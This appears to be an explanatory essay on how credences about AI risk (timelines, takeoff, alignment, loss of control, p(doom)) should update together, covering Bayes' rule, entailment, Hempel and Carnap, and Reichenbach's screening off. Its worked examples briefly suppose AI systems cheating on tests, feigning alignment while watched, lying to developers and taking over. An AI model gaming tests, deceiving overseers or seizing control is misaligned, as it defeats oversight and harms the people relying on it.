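# Shared Evidence and Logical Entailment: When Beliefs About AI Risk Should Move Together

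## The beliefs in question and how evidence changes them

Debate about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence centers on a few uncertain questions: when AI will match human workers, how fast it will improve after that, how hard it is to make these systems do what people intend, whether people could lose control of them, and whether the result could be human extinction or something close to it. Researchers and forecasters often answer in probabilities. Their answers tend to move together, though it is not always clear that they should.

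The best-known case is the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recalled that he had once thought human-level AI plausible but decades to centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His worry about catastrophe grew over the same winter and spring, and he signed a public letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, told a conference in May 2023 that he had recently changed his views about how well these systems reason. He also warned that they would learn to manipulate people and said he was not sure there was a solution (Fortune, 2023).

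Bengio's two changes of mind could be related in several ways. ChatGPT may have been evidence for each conclusion separately. He may have inferred one from the other, since there is less time to learn how to control human-level AI if it is only years away. Or he may have counted the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the shorter timelines.

The two beliefs also do not always rise together. In *how did you update on ai safety in 2023*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant's probability of doom had fallen because the range of views considered respectable in public debate had shifted so far towards taking the risk seriously. The participant called the drop moderate because timelines also looked shorter, which partly offset it.

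### Five beliefs about AI risk

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. The beliefs discussed here are all credences or sets of them. Scott Alexander published his own set in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It is a good example because he gives numbers for nearly everything. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

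| Alexander's forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| From AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| From AGI to AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| From AGI to the point of no return, after which people could not stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

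A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. Someone with short timelines puts most of the probability on the next several years. Two people can name different years without disagreeing if they have different capabilities in mind. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could come well before AI can do 90% of knowledge work. Forecasters also assume different conditions. Alexander assumes no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, while the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A person's timelines can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)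 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter.

Takeoff speed, or how fast AI improves after reaching human level, is a separate question from when AI reaches that level. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will go from matching people to far exceeding them quickly, perhaps in a year or less. One argument for this, which Bengio took from Hinton, is that computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. One argument against it is that there is less training data for skills above the human range than for skills within it. AI could reach human level late and then improve quickly, or reach it soon and improve slowly. In the AI Futures Project's second-quarter update for 2026, for example, timelines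 got slightly shorter, but takeoff got somewhat slower because the model now allows for the training that a software improvement needs before it takes effect.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People who believe alignment is hard think advanced systems will probably end up with goals their makers did not want unless developers bring much more effort or insight than they do now. The claim has to specify the amount of effort, because the risk depends on it even when the technical problem is the same. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, and a 20% chance given the work companies do now.

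Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. Expecting it means believing this will happen, whatever the consequences turn out to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a wider definition, which also covers people passively ceding control with no clear path to regaining it. Alexander's point of no return is related but different, because it concerns what an AI could do if it wanted to, and the world could pass that point with AI systems that don't want to.

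The last belief is a catastrophe estimate, or p(doom), which is the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers roughly this question. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with a minority of very high estimates pulling the mean up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, whose mean before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference, though AI had also progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Estimates depend at least as much on the threshold for catastrophe as on who is asked. When the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered an AI-driven event that kills 50 people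 or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert gave 62%. Someone could consistently hold that credence and a p(doom) of 1%.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

To ask whether two of these credences should move together, one needs a rule for how a single credence should move. The rule rests on conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. For a hypothesis H and an observation E:

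P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates conditional probability with American mortality. About 275 million Americans were alive on 1 January 2000 and roughly 2.4 million of them died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, so the chance of dying given that age was 8.2%. The reverse probability, that someone who died was 75 or over, was 57%.

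People easily confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, including in arguments about AI. "If AI were going to end in disaster, we would see systems that cheat on their tests" is a claim about the probability of cheating given disaster. The probability of disaster given cheating is a different number, which also depends on how often systems would cheat if everything turned out fine.

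Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the two directions. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

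The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4 and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive result raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, and the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

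Suppose someone has a 20% credence that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. A new system appears with abilities that this person would have given a 60% chance of existing by now if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, and the credence rises from 20% to 50%.

The 15% matters as much as the 60%. Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. An observation that the competitors predict equally well therefore doesn't support the hypothesis. If the person had expected the new system with probability 60% whether or not the hypothesis was true, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 20%, however impressive the system was.

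How far evidence moves a belief also depends on the starting credence. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a credence of 5% to about 17%, and one of 50% to 80%. A typical researcher from the 2023 survey and a typical member of the Harvard audience could agree exactly on how strong a piece of evidence is, both update correctly, and end up further apart in percentage points than before. So the size of a person's update is a poor guide to how strong they think the evidence was, unless we also know their starting credence.

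The average of someone's possible updated credences, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal their starting credence. In the example above, the chance of seeing the new system was 24% (20% × 60% plus 80% × 15%), and seeing it raised the credence from 20% to 50%. Had it failed to appear, the credence should have dropped to about 10.5%. The weighted average is 24% of 50% plus 76% of 10.5%, which is 20%. So if a friendly, obedient chatbot raises someone's catastrophe estimate because it might be hiding something, and a hostile one would have raised it too, at least one of those updates is wrong.

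Two claims are independent when learning that one is true doesn't change the credence in the other. The probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities if and only if they are independent. Alexander faces this issue on Astral Codex Ten. He had settled on a p(doom) of 20% before he thought an international pause on AI was realistic, and he now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed one in time. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no pause gives 12%. He considers this figure but rejects it, partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone better anyway, since longer timelines and early, frightening accidents help both diplomacy and alignment research.

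Some invented numbers illustrate how much that dependence matters. Suppose half the probability is on hopeful worlds, where catastrophe without a pause has a 5% chance and a pause has a 60% chance. The other half is on grim worlds, where the figures are 35% and 20%. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but pauses happen mostly in the worlds that need them least. Now suppose, generously, that a pause removes the danger altogether. The probability of catastrophe is then 15%, with 1% from the hopeful worlds (half of 5% × 40%) and 14% from the grim ones (half of 35% × 80%).

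### Why two credences move together

One reason is an inferential link, a connection through which a changed credence in one claim changes the credence in another without any further observation about the second. Bengio used to reason that because human-level AI was so far off, it would probably look quite different from current methods, and that existential concerns would become relevant only in a distant future. Once he thought human-level AI could come sooner, he lost that reason for comfort, whether or not he had learned anything new about how AI systems behave. Alexander's forecasts contain a more mechanical link. He describes his figure for the point of no return as a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of his other numbers, so it would be an error to change those numbers and leave that figure the same. Entailment, where one claim cannot be true unless another is, is the strictest link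 of this kind.

Another reason is shared evidence, meaning one observation that bears on two or more claims. Bengio noticed that language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about people and society, and that anyone could cheaply retrain one for malicious ends. The systems that shortened his timelines were therefore also evidence about misuse, and would have been even if his timelines had not changed. On Astral Codex Ten, the clearest candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Alexander gives it as an argument for an earlier date or a shorter gap in each of the first three rows of the table, and calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A good measurement of it would shift all three rows at once. It is harder to say whether the measurement should also shift his view of alignment once he has revised the dates (technically,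 whether the dates screen the measurement off from alignment).

Two credences can also rise together without shared evidence or logical entailment, because a person is frightened, because everyone in their circle has raised both, or because unrelated pieces of evidence happened to arrive in the same month. If the person counts one observation twice, neither reason justifies the extra increase, since the evidence doesn't support it.

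It is hard to tell from Bengio's account what changed his mind. He says that he started reading more about AI safety in 2023 and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. That may have been separate evidence about alignment. But he had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument about misalignment, and he still thought AI research was on a good path. Either the later reading contained something new, or shorter timelines made the old argument more persuasive to him, or the mood of spring 2023 influenced him. Bengio allows for the last explanation, writing that cognitive biases are most likely still involved in his own thinking.

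## Entailment: what one belief about AI risk forces on another

Claim A entails claim B when A cannot be true unless B is. "AI takes over by 2035" entails "AI capable of taking over exists by 2035", because an AI must be capable of taking over to do so. (A takeover is a loss of control so complete that AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens.) The reverse entailment does not hold, because capable AI could exist by 2035 and never try to take over, or try and fail.

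If A entails B, credence in A cannot exceed credence in B. Every way for A to be true is also a way for B to be true, and B may have other ways of being true besides:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least as large as P(A). Timelines therefore set an upper limit on near-term risk. Someone who gives 10% to takeover-capable AI by 2035 can give at most 10% to a takeover by 2035, however hard they think alignment is. Alexander gives even odds to AGI by 2034 and thinks the point of no return will probably come years after AGI, so his credence in a takeover by 2034 should be well below 50%.

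The probability a person gives to takeover-capable AI by some date caps the probability they can give to a takeover by then. Lowering the cap forces them to change their takeover estimate only if the cap falls below it. Suppose someone gives 40% to takeover-capable AI by 2035 and 12% to a takeover by then. If their timelines lengthen and the 40% drops to 5%, they must lower the 12% to 5% or less. If their timelines shorten and the 40% rises to 60%, they can consistently leave the 12% unchanged.

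They may still have a good reason to raise it. Their numbers imply a 30% chance of takeover given capable AI, and if that stays the same, the 12% becomes 18%. This link is weaker than entailment because one claim makes the other more probable without guaranteeing it, and it may no longer hold when the evidence changes. Suppose the new systems that shortened their timelines also turn out to be easy to oversee, so that the chance of takeover given capable AI falls from 30% to 15%. Then their credence in a takeover by 2035 should fall to 9%, even though they now expect capable AI sooner.

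### Evidence can support a claim and count against what it entails

Evidence for a claim is not necessarily evidence for what the claim entails. A takeover by 2035 entails a takeover at some time, but evidence that makes the early takeover more probable does not always make takeover as a whole more probable.

Suppose someone assigns a 5% probability to an early AI takeover, 25% to a later one and 70% to none. Then AI systems cause a serious incident, doing real damage against their operators' wishes, and people contain it. The person thinks such an incident had an 80% chance of happening in a world headed for early takeover, 20% in a world headed for later takeover and 40% in a world with no takeover.

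| World | Credence before | Chance of the incident | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early takeover | 5% | 0.8 | 4% | 10.8% |
| Later takeover | 25% | 0.2 | 5% | 13.5% |
| No takeover | 70% | 0.4 | 28% | 75.7% |
| All worlds | 100% | | 37% | 100% |

Credence in early takeover has risen from 5% to 10.8%, while credence in takeover overall has fallen from 30% to 24.3%. These changes are consistent with the entailment, which requires only that early takeover be no more probable than takeover overall.

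The 0.8 is easy to defend, since AI systems are probably already misbehaving in a world about to lose control of them. The 0.2 for later takeover can be lower than the 0.4 for no takeover because people may respond to an incident by spending more on security, slowing down, or passing laws, which would prevent some later takeovers. The numbers in the table imply that, if no early takeover happens, the chance of a later one is 32% without an incident and 15% with one. The person is therefore assuming that the later risk is about half as high when there has been an incident. With an early takeover, there may be too little time for precautions to help.

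A pessimist could reject that assumption. Companies might fix only the fault that caused the incident, or the alarm might fade within a year. If the incident had more than a 32% chance of happening in the later-takeover world, instead of 20%, seeing it would raise the overall credence in takeover. Two people can therefore agree that an incident makes early takeover more likely but disagree about whether it makes takeover more likely overall, because they disagree about how well institutions learn from accidents.

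### Hempel's condition and Carnap's objection

The philosopher Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, gave the name "special consequence condition" to the tempting principle that if an observation confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms every consequence of that hypothesis. He reasoned that the content of a consequence is all or part of the content of the hypothesis, so evidence for the hypothesis must also be evidence for the consequence.

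Rudolf Carnap objected that Hempel had mixed up two meanings of "confirm". As Salmon explains the objection in *Confirmation and Relevance*, people sometimes call a hypothesis confirmed when its probability on the evidence is high, which Carnap called firmness, and sometimes when the evidence has made it more probable, which is an increase in firmness. Hempel's condition holds for firmness because of the cap on credences. If A is above 90% and A entails B, then B is also above 90%. The condition fails for increases in firmness. In the table, the incident supports early takeover only by making it more probable, since early takeover is still improbable at 10.8%.

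Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, state exactly when the condition fails. Evidence for A lowers the probability of B when it lowers the probability of "B and not A" by more than it raises the probability of A. In the table, early takeover (A) gained 5.8 percentage points and later takeover ("B and not A") lost 11.5. Evidence that raises the probability of A without lowering that of "B and not A" always raises the probability of B.

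This failure also occurs outside AI. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), a company reports higher revenue. The report supports the hypothesis that every company in its industry grew, which entails that a particular rival grew. But the company may have taken customers from that rival, so the same report can make the rival's growth less likely.

Salmon discusses an example from Carnap in which evidence supports each of two hypotheses but counts against the claim that at least one of them is true. Ten players with equal chances enter a chess tournament: three senior women from out of town, two junior local women, two senior local men, two junior men from out of town and one junior local man. The news that a woman won raises the chance that the winner is from out of town from 50% to 60%, and does the same for the chance that the winner is a senior.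 But the chance that the winner is one or the other falls from 70% to 60%. This can happen only because the hypotheses overlap and the news shifts probability towards players who satisfy both. So someone who thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control can consistently become more worried about each and less worried about catastrophe overall if they think both could happen together, but not if they think the two exclude each other.

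The most practical instance may be testing. "This system is aligned" entails "this system isn't misaligned and behaving well only while people watch". Good behaviour in tests supports the first claim but may not support the second, since a system pretending to be aligned would behave well too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the credences are 50% aligned, 10% pretending and 40% openly misaligned, and that these systems pass a test with probability 95%, 100% and 30% respectively. A pass raises the credence in alignment from 50% to 68%, but it also raises the credence in pretence from 10% to 14%.

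### When support carries along a chain

Many arguments about AI have the form "this result supports short timelines, and short timelines support a higher catastrophe estimate, so this result supports a higher catastrophe estimate". Neither premise is an entailment, and the conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives a playing-card counterexample. Learning that a card is a heart supports its being red, and its being red supports its being a diamond, but learning that it is a heart rules out its being a diamond.

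Tomoji Shogenji's *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) shows that the chain holds if the middle claim screens off the evidence from the final one, meaning that once we know whether the middle claim is true or false, the evidence doesn't change the probability of the final claim. Roche showed that a weaker condition is enough, in which the evidence may change that probability as long as it doesn't lower it in either case. The chain can still hold when Roche's condition fails, so a failure casts doubt on the chain without refuting it.

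The takeover case fails Shogenji's condition. The evidence is the incident, the middle claim is early takeover, and the final claim is takeover at some time. If early takeover is true, takeover is certain with or without the incident. If early takeover is false, the incident lowers the chance of takeover from 26% to 15%, but the condition requires that chance to stay at 26%. Had it done so, the incident would have raised the overall chance of takeover from 30% to 34.3%. Instead, the overall chance falls to 24.3%, and the ten-point difference comes from the assumption about precautions.

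Someone who shortens their AI timelines because of a new result also needs to ask whether the result affects the risk of catastrophe in other ways. If AI improved through a method that makes its behaviour easier to check, for example, the result could both shorten timelines and lower the estimated risk of catastrophe.

### Four claimed entailments

Believing that there will be no human-level AI by 2040 does not entail believing that there will be no AI catastrophe by then. People could use narrower AI to design a pathogen, and an AI that is very good at hacking and persuasion might take control without matching people at most jobs. Replacing "human-level AI" with "AI capable of causing a catastrophe" makes the entailment hold, but also makes it nearly trivial. The first belief still strongly supports the second. Bengio once took comfort from similar reasoning, and he was entitled to some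 comfort while he believed human-level AI was far off.

If AI causes human extinction by 2050, an AI-driven event will have killed at least 50 people by then, barring a quibble about what counts as a single event. Anyone who adopts the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 62% for an event that is this deadly or very costly can therefore give at most 62% to extinction by 2050. This limit doesn't apply to a typical catastrophe estimate, which has no date and includes permanent disempowerment. People could lose power for good without such an event, or after 2050, so a p(doom) of 70% is consistent with the panel's 62%.

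Whether loss of control entails that alignment failed depends on whose intentions an aligned system serves. A user could intend something terrible and order the system to resist correction. The system would then be aligned with its user and beyond everyone else's control. The entailment fails even more easily under the wider definition of loss of control in the *Singapore Consensus*, since people could passively hand over decisions to AI systems that do exactly what they ask. The claim "if we solve alignment, we keep control" is logically equivalent, so it fails for the same reasons.

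Short timelines do not entail a high estimate of catastrophe. The belief that they do seems to come from reading a valid entailment backwards. A takeover by 2035 entails takeover-capable AI by 2035, so someone who gives 25% to the takeover has to give at least 25% to the AI. Someone who gives 25% to capable AI by 2035 can consistently give a takeover by then any probability up to 25%, including 0.1%. Hempel considered the backwards rule, that evidence for a claim also supports any stronger claim that entails it, and rejected it as a general principle. Combined with his other conditions, it would let the sight of a raven confirm Hooke's law about springs. The sight confirms "this is a raven", so it would also confirm the stronger claim "this is a raven and Hooke's law holds", and therefore Hooke's law.

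### Noticing an entailment for the first time

People don't see all the consequences of what they believe. A forecaster might read about chips and algorithms and give a 10% chance to takeover-capable AI by 2035. Separately, they might give a 30% chance to an AI takeover ever happening and guess that half of that risk falls before 2035, which makes 15%. The forecaster may not notice that these estimates are inconsistent until a friend points out that a takeover by 2035 can't be more likely than takeover-capable AI by 2035.

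The forecaster has to change something, even without a new observation. Suppose they realize on reflection that they put 9 of the 15 points on an impossible combination, a takeover by 2035 without AI capable of it. They can remove those 9 points and scale the remaining 91 back up to 100. This one logical relation rightly changes all three beliefs. Takeover by 2035 falls from 15% to 6.6%, capable AI by 2035 rises from 10% to 11%, and takeover at any time falls from 30% to 23.1%.

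Striking out is only one way to make the numbers consistent. If the forecaster has better grounds for the 15% than for the 10%, they could raise the 10% instead. The entailment rules out the old pair of numbers, but the new pair should depend on how good the reasons behind each number were.

Standard Bayesian theory can't describe this episode. As Eva and Hartmann (2020) point out in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, it treats rational agents as logically omniscient, with credence 1 in every logical truth, so they can never learn one. The philosopher Daniel Garber relaxed that assumption in 1983 to deal with a puzzle about the history of physics. Astronomers knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity implied it, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But an observation everyone is already certain of has probability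 1 whether or not the theory is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't support the theory. Garber's answer was that physicists had learned that the theory entails the anomaly, and he gave that claim its own credence. Ruling out impossible combinations wouldn't have been enough, because nobody had any credence left on "general relativity is true and the anomaly isn't real".

*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, is a more ambitious treatment of uncertainty about logic. It describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time, often predicting patterns in which statements are true long before it could check them. Its standard of good reasoning is, roughly, that no efficiently computable strategy for betting against these probabilities can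 win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

Garber's approach would also justify some changes of belief about AI. Suppose someone gives 20% to the hypothesis that training teaches AI systems to care about their scores above all else. They have known for years that such systems sometimes cheat on tests, and they now work out that the hypothesis implies this cheating. Suppose they think such a connection had a 60% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Their credence should then rise to 33%.

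Philosophers disagree about when a discovery like this should count in a theory's favour. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson suggested that the discovery is often that a hypothesis adequately explains the evidence, and that it matters whether its best competitor does too. That fits the AI example well, since badly written tests could also explain the cheating. Eva and Hartmann think this improves on earlier proposals, but they find that its conditions allow a hypothesis to lose credence when people learn that it explains the evidence and its competitor doesn't. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style*, rejects the approach and argues that classical Bayesian theory can solve the Mercury puzzle without it. The forecaster's credences of 15% and 10% are inconsistent on any of these views.

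It matters how the person in the cheating example came by the hypothesis. According to one school of thought described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence can't support a theory that someone built to fit it, because the theory was bound to fit. If the person invented the hypothesis to explain the cheating, the 60% and the 30% should both be close to 100%, and their credence should stay near 20%.

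## One observation, several beliefs: common causes and screening off

Few beliefs about AI risk entail one another. More often, a new development makes several of them more or less probable, and it is hard to work out how much each should change. Two people could see the same new AI system, shorten their timelines by the same amount, and correctly change their estimates of catastrophe risk by different amounts.

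In the examples below, E is the AI development, T is the claim that powerful AI will arrive within ten years, and R is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Screening off

T screens off E from R when, once we know whether T is true, E tells us nothing more about R:

P(R given T and E) = P(R given T)

P(R given not-T and E) = P(R given not-T)

The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses a standard example, the barometer. A storm is more likely when the barometer is falling, but air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. If the pressure drops and the barometer doesn't move because it is broken, a storm is just as likely as if it were working.

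People often write down only the first equation. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, argues that Reichenbach wavered between the full condition and a weaker one that covers only particular cases. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) state both equations in *Screening off generalized*. Both are needed, because in the previous section's example of the contained AI incident, the failure of the second equation alone turned a rise in the overall risk into a fall.

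Screening off often fails. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, give the example of academic philosophers. Having a doctorate makes someone more likely to be well paid, but among people with doctorates, salary still depends on subject.

### A chain, and Jeffrey's rule

In a chain, E affects the probability of R only through T. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to powerful AI within ten years (T), and thinks a catastrophe (R) has a 30% chance if it arrives by then and a 10% chance otherwise. Their catastrophe estimate is therefore 14% (20% × 30% plus 80% × 10%). Then a system appears (E) that is four times as probable if T is true as if it is false. Their probability for T rises to 50%, which raises their catastrophe estimate to 20% (50% × 30% plus 50% × 10%). That is the full effect of E on R, so raising the estimate again because the system was impressive would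 count the same evidence twice.

The second calculation used the new credence in T and the old conditional probabilities, and E itself didn't appear in it. This is Jeffrey's rule:

new P(R) = new P(T) × P(R given T) + new P(not-T) × P(R given not-T)

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted a rule for evidence that people can't put into words. In his example, someone listens to a recording of Shakespeare, knowing that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinking the two about equally likely. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes 90% sure it is Gielgud but can't describe the features of the sound that justified the change. The listener also thinks that Olivier probably loved the actress Vivien Leigh and that Gielgud probably didn't. If we invent probabilities of 90% and 10% for these, the credence that the reader loved Leigh falls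 from 50% to 18%, because hearing the voice doesn't change either probability.

Jeffrey called this last condition rigidity. The rule is correct if and only if the update leaves the conditional probabilities, here P(R given T) and P(R given not-T), unchanged. He insisted that the rule has no other justification and is sometimes wrong. The rule suits beliefs about AI well, since many people changed their timelines after an afternoon with a chatbot and would struggle to say exactly what they had observed. They can still pass the change on to their other beliefs, provided they learned nothing that afternoon about how dangerous powerful AI would be if it came.

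A chain also limits how far R can move. The change in R equals the change in T multiplied by the gap between the two conditional probabilities. In the example, that is 30 points × 0.2, or 6 points. Even if T became certain, R would reach only 30%, so if this person's catastrophe estimate jumps from 14% to 40% after a product release, shorter timelines can't fully explain the jump. Shogenji and Roche (2014) proved more generally in *Dwindling Confirmation* that, under screening off, evidence supports the far end of a chain less than it supports the middle. Here E multiplies the odds on T by 4 and the odds on R by only about 1.5.

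### A common cause

Two things can also be correlated because both depend on a third. In *The Common Cause Principle*, Hofer-Szabó quotes Reichenbach's claim that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause" and his example of two lamps that go out at the same moment. It is unlikely that both bulbs burned out together, so we look for a blown fuse.

Under his common cause principle, if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both. Each is more probable when the earlier event happens than when it doesn't, and the earlier event screens off one from the other. Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. On 10% of nights the food is tainted, and each actor then falls ill with probability 80%. On other nights the probability is 10%. Each actor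 is ill on 17% of nights, so if the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights. The actual figure is 7.3%. Tainted food accounts for the whole excess, because once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

Reichenbach had in mind objective probabilities that one could estimate from many nights of theatre, whereas beliefs about AI are credences in claims that will turn out true or false once. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) contains an argument that connects the two. Suppose a person believes that X is the complete common cause of Y and Z, and that everything has causes that determine it. Then they should think that X and some other factors determine Y, and that X and some different factors determine Z. If the two sets of other factors have no causal connection, the person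 should treat them as independent. Once they know X, learning about Y should not change their credence in Z.

In the AI case, the common cause could be a fact about the technology. Let H be the hypothesis that scaling known methods (training larger models with more data and computing power) is enough to reach powerful AI. If H is true, powerful AI will probably come sooner. A pessimist might add that it will also be more dangerous, because developers will be able to build it without understanding how it works. Suppose T has probability 60% under H and 20% otherwise, R has probability 30% under H and 10% otherwise, and T and R are independent given H. If a new system raises the credence in H from 25% to 50%, T rises from 30% to 40% and R from 15% to 20%.

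In this structure, which Reichenbach called a fork, R went up because H did, not because T did. Someone who mistakes the fork for a chain would take their old conditional probabilities of catastrophe, 20% if T is true and 12.9% if it is false, and apply Jeffrey's rule to the change in T. They would get 15.7%, less than a point above where they started, but the right answer is 20%. Using the wrong structure can therefore lead people to undercount evidence, although those who worry about inflated catastrophe estimates usually worry about double-counting.

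| | Chain, before E | Chain, after E | Fork, before E | Fork, after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI within ten years (T) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Catastrophe (R) | 14% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if T is true | 30% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Catastrophe if T is false | 10% | 10% | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The last two rows show the source of the error. They stay fixed in the chain, as Jeffrey's condition requires, but rise in the fork because E makes H more probable in both kinds of world. Jeffrey's rule still works in the fork if we apply it to H, the claim that E bears on directly.

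An optimist can accept the same fork and reach the opposite conclusion. They might think powerful AI built by scaling would be less dangerous than AI built by some unknown method, because it would resemble today's models, which people have spent years training and testing. If we swap the two figures, so that the probability of R is 10% under H and 30% otherwise, observing the same system lowers the catastrophe estimate from 25% to 20% while still shortening timelines. The optimist and the pessimist agree about the evidence and about H, but they disagree about what H implies for safety, and looking at T can't settle that.

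### Telling a chain from a fork

Readers can ask themselves whether this development would still change their estimate of catastrophe if they already knew for certain that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, and then whether it would if they knew for certain that it wouldn't. If the answer is no both times, the structure is a chain. In the fork, the answer is yes both times, since the estimate rises from 20% to 25% in one case and from 12.9% to 16.7% in the other.

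The direction of causation between E and T doesn't matter for this test. The new system may help bring about powerful AI, or it may be an early symptom of powerful AI that was already close. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if T is the middle claim, all these arrangements imply the same pattern of independence, so they call for the same arithmetic. The test depends on which claim does the screening off, and in the fork that claim is H.

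A yes can also have a simpler explanation than a fork. The development may be direct evidence about danger, for example if the new system lied to its developers. Or T may be too coarse, because "within ten years" covers both next year and the ninth year. A system that makes next year much more likely may then raise the risk estimate even of someone who already knew T was true.

Suppose the 20% credence in T consists of 4% for arrival within three years, where catastrophe has a 50% chance, and 16% for arrival in three to ten years, where it has a 25% chance. The average chance of catastrophe given T is 30%, as before. We then observe E, which has a probability of 80% if arrival is within three years, 30% if it is in three to ten, and 10% if it is later. T rises to 50%, as in the chain, but 20 of those 50 points are now on arrival within three years. The chance of catastrophe given T therefore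 rises from 30% to 35%, and the estimate for R should be 22.5% instead of 20%.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an example in which a coarse claim leads to a bigger error. Queen Victoria's son Leopold had haemophilia, his daughter Alice carried the gene for it, and her son Rupert had the disease. If Alice is a carrier, Rupert's chance of having it is one half whatever Leopold's condition was. But "Alice is not a carrier" is true both if she has no copy of the gene and if she has two, in which case she has the disease herself. If Leopold was a haemophiliac, she must have two, and Rupert is certain to have the disease. If Leopold was healthy, she has none, and Rupert won't have it. So knowing only whether Alice is a carrier doesn't screen off Rupert's condition from Leopold's. Distinguishing between no copies, one copy and two fixes the problem. The equivalent for AI is to pass on the change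 in a whole timeline distribution, year by year if necessary, instead of the change in a single yes-or-no claim.

### Objections to the common cause principle

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory that makes a chemical by a process that works 80% of the time, purely by chance. Whenever it works, it also releases a pollutant. Once the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant each have probability 80%, and so does getting both, whereas independence would require 64%. The common cause therefore doesn't screen off its effects. One reply is that no such factory exists, but that only helps if the principle is a generalization about the actual world, not if it is meant to be true by definition. Quantum mechanics also provides similar real cases. Measurements on entangled particles are correlated even at distances that rule out any influence between them. Physicists can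 exclude common causes too, if they assume that the causes act locally and don't also influence which measurements the experimenters choose.

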